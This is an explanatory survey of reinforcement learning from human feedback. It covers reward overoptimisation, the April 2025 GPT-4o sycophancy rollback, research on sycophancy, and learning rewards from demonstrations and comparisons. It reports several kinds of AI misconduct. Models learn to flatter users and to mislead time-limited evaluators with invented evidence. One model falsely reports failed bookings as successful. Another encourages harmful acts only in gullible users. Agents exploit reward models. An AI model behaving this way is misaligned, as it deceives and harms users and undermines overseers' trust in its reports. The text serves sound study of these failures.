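A simple remedy is to stop training before quality falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At a given distance from the original model, the gold score was about the same with and without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the right stopping point depends on the number of comparisons. In a simplified model of the problem, they proved that the gain in true quality is at most

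s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and s is the standard deviation of quality. The best of N random answers is about s × √(2 log N) better than average, and M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, of which a share p is relevant. Optimising beyond K = log(1 + 2pM) therefore can't help. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit by at most log 2, or 0.69.

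To test this, the researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, judged by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. The best achievable gold score rose roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and √log M grows by only 40% over this range. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but returns diminish quickly with either. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model against the proxies, so the result may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

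Developers can also collect new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the optimisation into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold score, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. This assumes that every round works as well as the first, which they did not test.

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose three models score an answer 2, 2 and −1. The average is 1, and the most cautious choice is the lowest score, −1. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that both rules are special cases of

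r̃ = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With a very large β, this gives the average, and with a very small β, the lowest score. With β = 1, our answer gets a score of about 0. A third common rule, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average, is an approximation of the same formula.

Such ensembles make overoptimisation less severe, but they fail when all the models make the same mistake. If all three had learned to favour longer answers, they would all give a long but bad answer a high score. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that even ensembles of separately pretrained models share some errors. It also cites a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, in which disagreement between reward models was only weakly related to how wrong they were. The models in that study all came from the same language model, which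 may have made them too similar. Ensembles also take more computing power to train or run, as *UMM-RM* (2025) points out, while a single improved reward model can still have systematic biases.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a method that needs only one reward model. The method lowers the reward for answers whose internal features differ too much from those of the supervised model's answers, because the reward model is less reliable on them.

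*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models that first trained on fixed comparisons, as in DPO, and then continued with reinforcement learning. In these experiments, keeping a model close to its reference model in the first phase made it exploit the reward model's errors more in the second, whereas developers usually assume it makes the second phase safer.

### What a comparison leaves out

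Suppose a rater rejects one answer because of a spelling mistake and another because it recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. Both choices look the same in the data. The Bradley-Terry model estimates how strong a preference is only from how consistently people choose, so if everyone prefers A to B, it can't distinguish between A being 5 points better and 50 points better.

Scores would provide more information than comparisons, but they can be harder to learn from, even when they are consistent. On the simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that training on comparisons worked much better than training on exact scores calculated by a program, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

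Raters also disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and usually only one of them judged each pair, so the data rarely showed which answers were controversial. A single reward model then combines their preferences into one score for each answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The Bradley-Terry model gives short answers an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. If the reference model writes both kinds equally often and β = 0.1, the optimal model under the DPO formula writes short answers 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters prefer long ones.

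So it matters who the raters are. InstructGPT's contractors mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed OpenAI's instructions and judged answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers, without knowing where the answers would be used. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with this group's preferences, not with human values in general. They suggest that developers could give more weight to the people an answer affects, or build models that adapt to different groups.

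People comparing clips or texts can't see everything that matters. The standard rewards for simulated robots penalise large forces in the joints because such forces would wear out a real robot. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because people can't see the forces in a video. Similarly, a reader of a long report can't tell from the text whether its figures are correct, and may prefer a confident but wrong answer to a careful one.

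Other sources of reward can cover some of these gaps. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic had a language model compare answers according to human-written principles. This is much cheaper than human labour but passes on the model's own biases. A program can check maths problems with known answers, or code that has to pass a set of tests, without a reward model. The agent can still exploit a badly written test, and no such test exists for whether a letter of condolence has the right tone.

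## When users' ratings made GPT-4o flatter them

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a language model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it four days later because the model had become too agreeable. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. The update's training included a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Experiments have since clarified how such ratings can teach a model to flatter or mislead people, but ratings are probably not the only cause of sycophancy.

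### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several rewards, such as those for answers that are correct, safe or popular with users. The GPT-4o update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

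A small increase in the weight given to thumbs-up ratings can be enough to make flattery score higher than honesty. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If predicted thumbs-up makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. At 30%, the flattering answer does, 0.69 to 0.68.

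Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. OpenAI released the new version because users had reacted well to it. The user trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly tested the model on the same kind of judgement that the new reward had trained it to satisfy.

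OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives an example, credited to Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

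Users could see the flattery themselves, but they have only OpenAI's word for what caused it. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no reward weights, test scores or comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its two accounts also differ in emphasis. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training. The later one describes the reward based on those ratings as an addition in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

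Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give testers' impressions more weight, and block releases over behavioural problems even if users liked the new version. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. Again, we have only the company's statement that it would do these things.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

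People also praise too generously when they train simpler agents, and even a small bias can cause problems. Suppose a user states a wrong date, the model can either agree or correct it, and raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices scores the agreeing answer log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher than the correction.

If the language model simply copied the raters' choices, it would agree 55% of the time. But by the formula behind DPO, the best policy for this reward multiplies the original odds of agreeing by exp(0.2/β), where β is again the strength of the KL penalty:

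| Agreement before training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 74% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The same process can reduce sycophancy. If β = 0.1 and raters chose the correction 55% of the time, a model that started at 50% agreement would end up at 12%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a general formula for the change in agreement. In the notation used here, it is

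change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of agreeing answers before training, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. If the model almost never agrees with a mistake to begin with, p(1 − p) is close to zero, which protects it unless the optimisation is strong.

Because of the exponential, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many with low ones. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 0.5, while every correction scores 0.1. Corrections score higher on average, 0.1 against 0.05. But with β = 0.1, a model that initially agrees half the time ends up agreeing 85% of the time.

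Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When a reward model picked the best of several answers, giving it more answers to choose from increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

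### Whether raters prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for this bias in the comparisons Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers calculated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

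In a second experiment, crowdworkers compared possible replies to a user who believed one of 266 misconceptions. They usually preferred a correction with an explanation to a convincing answer that agreed with the misconception, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 chose the agreeing answer over the explained correction in 45% of the hardest cases. It chose agreement over a correction without an explanation 95% of the time, but this comparison was uneven because the researchers had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts using a similar reward model, while the corrections gave no reasons.

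Agreement is often the right response, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid as well as how far each answer agreed with it. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons by people in five countries.

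The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether human raters reward flattery therefore depends on who they are, what they are rating and what instructions they receive, although the study can't separate these influences.

### Sycophancy before any ratings

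If ratings were the main cause, sycophancy should rise sharply when a model trains on them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this using three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. They tested whether the models gave up correct answers when challenged, sided with the user's opinions, or flattered people who asked for advice.

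After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and some forms of sycophancy increased during it.

But Yang and colleagues tested models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models had written much of the text used for fine-tuning. Those larger models had been trained on preferences, so they may have passed on a bias that came from raters. The study also didn't test a reward based on users' thumbs ratings, so its results can't show what happened to GPT-4o.

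### More convincing, but no more correct

Raters can also reward errors they don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. Evaluators then judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

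For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on judgments by people who had evaluated answers to such questions without a time limit. For the programs, they based the reward only on whether the code passed two easy tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on similar tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
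|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, untimed judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely changed. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone, but after training they argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. They also wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of them.

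Evaluators used the full three minutes per question both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for answers that were actually correct, it became more accurate and misled people much less often. The misleading behaviour therefore came from the flaws in the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

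### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

A model trained on users' own ratings can also adapt to the person it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate the users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety, on conversations that received especially good or bad ratings.

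In one setting, the model tried to book tickets, but the booking tool returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they gave it good ratings when it did.

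Most people would presumably not reward a therapist for this, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did to 2%. The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It identified them from descriptions of their character, for example as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. This also happened when the descriptions didn't reveal which users were gullible, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

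We should expect this from a model that maximises ratings. It would get bad ratings from 98% of users if it encouraged everyone, and from the other 2% if it encouraged no one. It gets good ratings from both groups by treating them differently.

The researchers designed the simulated users to give harmful answers good ratings, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would do the same. But it shows that a model could learn to target such people even if they were a small minority of users. Paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

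### Current models and their users

Sycophancy is still common. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which users stated a wrong belief and the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the finished models sided with the user's opinion 92% to 94% of the time, where 50% would have been neutral.

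Personal information about a user can make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions designed to invite undue agreement. When they put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. Including earlier conversations also raised it, even when they were with a different user, while a long neutral text slightly lowered it. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

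Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic models made users less inclined to act considerately towards others, more dependent on the model, and more extreme and overconfident in their views. In another, a sycophantic model misled beginners who were trying to solve problems. Yet according to *A Rational Analysis*, participants trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. So we can't rely on users to rate a flattering model badly.

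### Would better ratings be enough?

In its first account, OpenAI more or less blamed hasty or careless ratings rather than human feedback itself. The company promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, was more sceptical and thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

A delayed rating would help in cases like the false bookings, because a user who arrives at the airport without a ticket is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. But the delay has to be long enough for the harm to appear. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings later in the conversation, so the model learned to encourage users to try it and leave out the risks. Waiting longer also makes it harder to work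 out which responses led to the rating, and a user who has come to depend on a flattering model may still be satisfied months later.

Careful raters can help, but only partly. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem that its user trial missed, and in the Community Alignment comparisons some groups of raters hardly favoured agreement. But in Wen and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with a reward model based on untimed judgements still misled people. Those evaluators had only three minutes, so we don't know whether it would also have misled people with unlimited time.

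Evaluators could also get help, for example from a program that writes test cases or a second model that criticises the answer. This seems promising for code, since the evaluators' own tests were too simple to catch the errors. But Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such aids haven't tested them on errors that are both subtle and misleading.

Using language models to replace human raters or filter training data doesn't remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automatic judge favour agreement. A small model trained by judges that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained by judges that played them down. Williams and colleagues had a language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the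 trained model then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

Developers can also penalise sycophancy directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example with the wrong date, subtracting 0.2 points would cancel the raters' bias, so training wouldn't change how often the model agrees. They proved that the right penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible, but they haven't tested this in practice. The method needs a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

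Penalizing sycophancy too broadly could make a model keep a wrong answer even after a user corrects it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that sycophancy is closely connected to the useful ability to adapt to new information in a conversation, so reducing sycophancy may weaken that ability.

Tests for sycophancy would have given OpenAI's testers firmer evidence than a feeling, though standard tests can miss a model that flatters only some people. Williams and colleagues trained a model on feedback from users, 2% of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. It scored the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. To catch it, testers would have to include the kinds of users involved in training and compare the model's responses to them.

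## Combining demonstrations, gaze and ratings in one learner

The owner of a kitchen robot may show it how to put a mug away, look at the mug while doing so, and later pick the better of two attempts. Reward-rational choice, a framework Jeon and colleagues proposed in 2020, treats each of these as a choice from a set of options, and so as evidence about the same reward. In practice, researchers have mostly combined demonstrations with comparisons, which often works better than using either alone. But if the robot has the wrong model of its teacher, more evidence can make it more confident in the wrong reward.

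### What the person could have done instead

The formula for noisily rational choice requires the options the person had and the behaviour each one stands for. In a comparison, the options are already recordings of behaviour. A push or a sentence has no reward of its own, so Jeon and colleagues first translate it into robot behaviour, a step they call grounding.

| What the person does | Her options | Behaviour her choice stands for |
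|---|---|---|
| Gives a demonstration | Every path she could have shown | The path she showed |
| Compares two recordings | The two recordings | The one she picked |
| Presses "good" or "bad" | The two keys | What the robot did, or what she had expected |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The path so far, followed by standing still |
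| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she could have given | Any path that fits the instruction |
| Writes a reward | Every reward she could have written | What the robot does in training with that reward |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state she could have left it in | Whatever she did to leave it that way |

The last row means a robot can learn from what people did before it arrived. If the shortest way to the door crosses a carpet but the carpet is spotless, people have probably been walking around it.

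The options also help the robot interpret instructions. A robot can obey "don't go on the carpet" by standing still, but an owner who wanted that would have said "stay there". Because "stay there" is among her options, the formula makes it less likely that she wants the robot to stand still.

A glance doesn't correspond to any particular path, so a designer who wants to use gaze has to add an assumption, for example that people look more often at things they care about.

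### Three pieces of evidence about a mug

If the signals are independent once we know the reward r, the probability of observing all of them is the product

P(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × P(c₂ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r)

where c₁ to cₙ are the person's choices. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses equally likely: the owner cares about keeping the mug upright, or she cares about nothing in particular and chooses at random. With β = 1, it then observes the following:

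- **A demonstration.** She could have moved the mug along three paths and takes the only one that keeps it upright. If she cares, this path is worth 2 points more than the others, so she takes it with probability e² / (e² + 2), or 0.79. If she doesn't, the probability is one third.
- **A comparison.** She picks the recording in which the mug stays upright, which is worth 1 point more to her if she cares.
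- **A glance.** She looks at the mug and not at the kettle. We assume that people do this 80% of the time if they care about the mug and half the time if they don't.

| Evidence | Probability if she cares | Probability if she doesn't | Probability that she cares, so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 50% |
| Demonstration | 0.79 | 0.33 | 70% |
| Comparison | 0.73 | 0.50 | 78% |
| Glance | 0.80 | 0.50 | 85% |

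The order of the feedback does not affect the result. However, no amount of evidence from one kitchen can distinguish between two rewards that favour the same choices there. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which also uses reward-rational choice, therefore selects the environments as well as the feedback.

### How the robot becomes too confident

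We can multiply the probabilities only if each signal adds new information. An eye tracker that records 300 points a second records ten in a thirtieth of a second. If the robot counts these as ten independent glances, it calculates a 99.7% probability that the owner cares about the mug, although she has looked at it only once.

Even the single glance may add no information. Anybody who moves a mug has to look at it, so the probability of a glance during the demonstration may be 80% under both hypotheses, in which case the robot's estimate should stay at 78%. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) also found that people look more at cues that help them monitor their own control when a device restricts their movement or view. An operator may therefore stare at the gripper because it is hard to steer.

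If the remote control can't produce the other two paths, the learner also can't learn anything from the demonstration. It can then use only the comparison, so the right answer is 59% instead of 85%.

People can also choose how to teach, and a robot can learn from that choice. If a robot's owner switches it off when she could have pushed its arm, she probably thought no push would have helped. Jeon and colleagues tested this in a simulated world with lava, where a robot learned more about the reward when it took into account the person's choice between switching it off and correcting it. But when the simulated person chose between the two at random, a robot that still treated the choice as meaningful drew badly wrong conclusions about the reward.

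*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In the paper's example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

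In a simulation, simulated people demonstrated routes past lava to a robot that assumed they were choosing from a different set of routes than they really were. When both sets contained the best route, the robot tended to be overconfident if it left out some of the person's options and underconfident if it added others. Neither error changed the robot's performance much on average.

The worst results came when the person couldn't choose the best route and the robot's list of her options also left out some routes she could have chosen. The robot then lost 2.1 points on average compared with a robot given her real options, and almost 25 in one case. Reaching the goal was worth only 2 points. Suppose she has two long routes through lava and takes the slightly better one. If the robot's list leaves out the other route and wrongly includes several short routes with less lava, her choice looks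 like the worst one available, and the robot infers that she prefers long routes through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that a person considered too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst case less likely. In another test, though, assuming too many options led the robot to learn a poor reward. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean "end". The robot assumed she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere.

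### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations and comparisons in nine Atari games without showing the agent the score. An expert game tester demonstrated 12 to 84 minutes of play per game. The agent first learned to imitate the tester, then practised with a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of play, which would take a person about nine hours to make. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons by choosing the clip with more points.

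With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations made a large difference in four games and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. These are average scores in five of the games, with 6,800 comparisons:

| Game | Human demonstrator | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
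| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an untrained agent almost never scores, so most pairs of early clips are equally bad and the agent learns nothing from comparisons between them. Demonstrations help it reach parts of the game where some clips are better than others. But in Enduro, the demonstrator played worse than the agents, and imitation hurt their performance.

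The scores in the last column come from agents that also learned from automatic comparisons. The computer paired clips from the agent's first attempts with clips of the tester and counted the tester's as better. This made the demonstrations evidence about the reward, as in reward-rational choice, as well as behavior to copy. The automatic comparisons helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge but hurt in Breakout, where the tester never used the best strategy of sending the ball behind the wall.

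When contractors made the comparisons, the agents did about as well in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, but these had a large effect only in Montezuma's Revenge. They also judged the agents on more than the score. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized the agent for dying, which doesn't affect the score, and it became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball go to get an easy hit after the restart. The reward model was wrong about the score, but it had partly learned what the contractors were rewarding.

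Demonstrations didn't prevent overoptimisation. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and used them to train new agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. The models were fairly accurate over long stretches of play but less so from moment to moment, and an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong time. When the annotator kept making comparisons during training, they could mark such exploits as bad once they appeared, so the exploits didn't last.

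Jeon and colleagues later let a simulated robot request whichever kind of teaching would narrow down the reward most. Demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for making fine distinctions. Ibarz and colleagues had used a similar order, and InstructGPT's training also followed one.

### Learning from good and bad demonstrations

The formula for a demonstration includes a sum over every path the person could have taken, and nobody can list all the paths of a robot with many joints. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid this with a method called LEOPARD, which compares a demonstration only with what the agent has actually done:

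P(d) = exp(βR(d)) / (exp(βR(d)) + Σ exp(βR(a)))

Here R is the reward model's score, d is the demonstration, and the sum runs over the agent's recorded attempts a. If β = 1, the demonstration scores 2 and three attempts each score 0, the formula gives the demonstration a probability of 71%. If the agent improves until its attempts each score 1.5, this falls to 35%, so the reward model must be trained to detect what still makes the demonstration better. This assumes that the demonstration is better, which stops being true once the agent outperforms the demonstrator, as in Enduro.

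LEOPARD can also learn from failures. If someone deliberately demonstrates spilling a drink, the method treats the robot's own attempts as better than that demonstration. People can also rank the demonstrations and give comparisons as usual. LEOPARD trains one reward model on all this feedback at once. The standard approach trains on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, so the model may forget some of what it learned from the demonstrations.

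Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs per condition. Given demonstrations and comparisons, it beat the standard approach and another combined method on all four. They also tested which mix of teaching worked best, reducing the amount of each kind when they added another:

| Task | Best mix |
|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Good demonstrations only |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | Good demonstrations only |
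| Half Cheetah (a two-legged robot) | Good demonstrations and comparisons |
| Cliff Walking | Good and bad demonstrations and comparisons |

The results were noisy, but combining good demonstrations with comparisons consistently worked well. All the feedback came from programs. The demonstrators were agents trained on the true reward, and the comparisons exactly followed the formula for noisily rational choice, so the experiments don't show how well LEOPARD learns from people who teach differently.

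*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) simulated six types of feedback and found that they had complementary strengths. Reward models trained on several types could perform well, but the paper says they need more study. Which type helps most depends on the task and the method. In *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations*, Verma and Acar found that praise from a human observer helped more than demonstrations did in a game where two agents have to shoot at the same spaceship.

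### A teacher whose habits are unknown

Jeon and colleagues justify the formula for noisily rational choice by maximum entropy. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, the formula gives the most random distribution of choices consistent with that average. For two options that differ by 1 point, β = 1 corresponds to an average loss of 0.27 points. But if we also know something else about her mistakes, such as that she overlooks dull packaging, the argument no longer supports the formula.

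Even if her mistakes are random, the robot needs an accurate estimate of how common they are. Suppose the owner demonstrates one of the two paths that tip the mug. If the robot assumes she is a very careful operator (β = 3), the probability it assigns to her caring about the mug drops from 50% to below 1%. If it correctly assumes she is clumsy with the remote control (β = 0.5), the probability drops only to 39%.

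*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested, in simulation and with real people, how assumptions about human rationality affect what a robot learns. Overestimating how rational people are could severely damage what the robot learned. Estimating the rationality parameter β from people's actual behaviour, separately for each kind of feedback, gave better results even when their mistakes were systematic. Comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people made very poor choices, even with the same β for both.

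Choices alone can't separate β from the size of the rewards, so a designer needs some choices for which the reward is known. For example, the owner could compare recordings according to a rule the designer sets. If the owner picks the better recording 62% of the time when it is better by 1 point, her β for comparisons is about 0.5. Her β may be different when she uses the remote control.

A robot that can't run such a test can treat β as another unknown. If it considers values of 0.5 and 3 equally likely, the bad demonstration reduces the probability that she cares to 24%, and the robot can use her later choices to learn which value fits her better. This only accounts for differences in how often she makes mistakes.

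Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, argues that every learning algorithm contains an interpretation of the teacher, whether or not its designer intended one. He gives the example of a teacher who eats sweets in front of the television. She knows the sweets will damage her teeth, and she doesn't want the robot to eat sweets or find a more efficient way to damage teeth. An algorithm that models her as pursuing a clear goal with a few random slips misinterprets her behaviour, and estimating β more precisely won't correct that.

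Ratings are also easy to misinterpret, because people change their standards and use praise to communicate. Reward-rational choice can represent some of this if the robot knows what the person expected. Cederborg reports that none of the models tested in one set of experiments captured all of people's habits in using reward buttons. He doubts that a perfect interpretation is possible but argues that experiments can identify better ones.

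A robot can sometimes tell that its model is wrong because the person does something outside the options it assumed. Freedman and colleagues say it should then fall back on safe behaviour. In the peanut example, the robot would not detect its mistake, because the packet the shopper bought was one of the options it assumed. The researchers therefore suggest that robots could check their assumptions with the person, for example by asking whether she had seen the cheaper packet.
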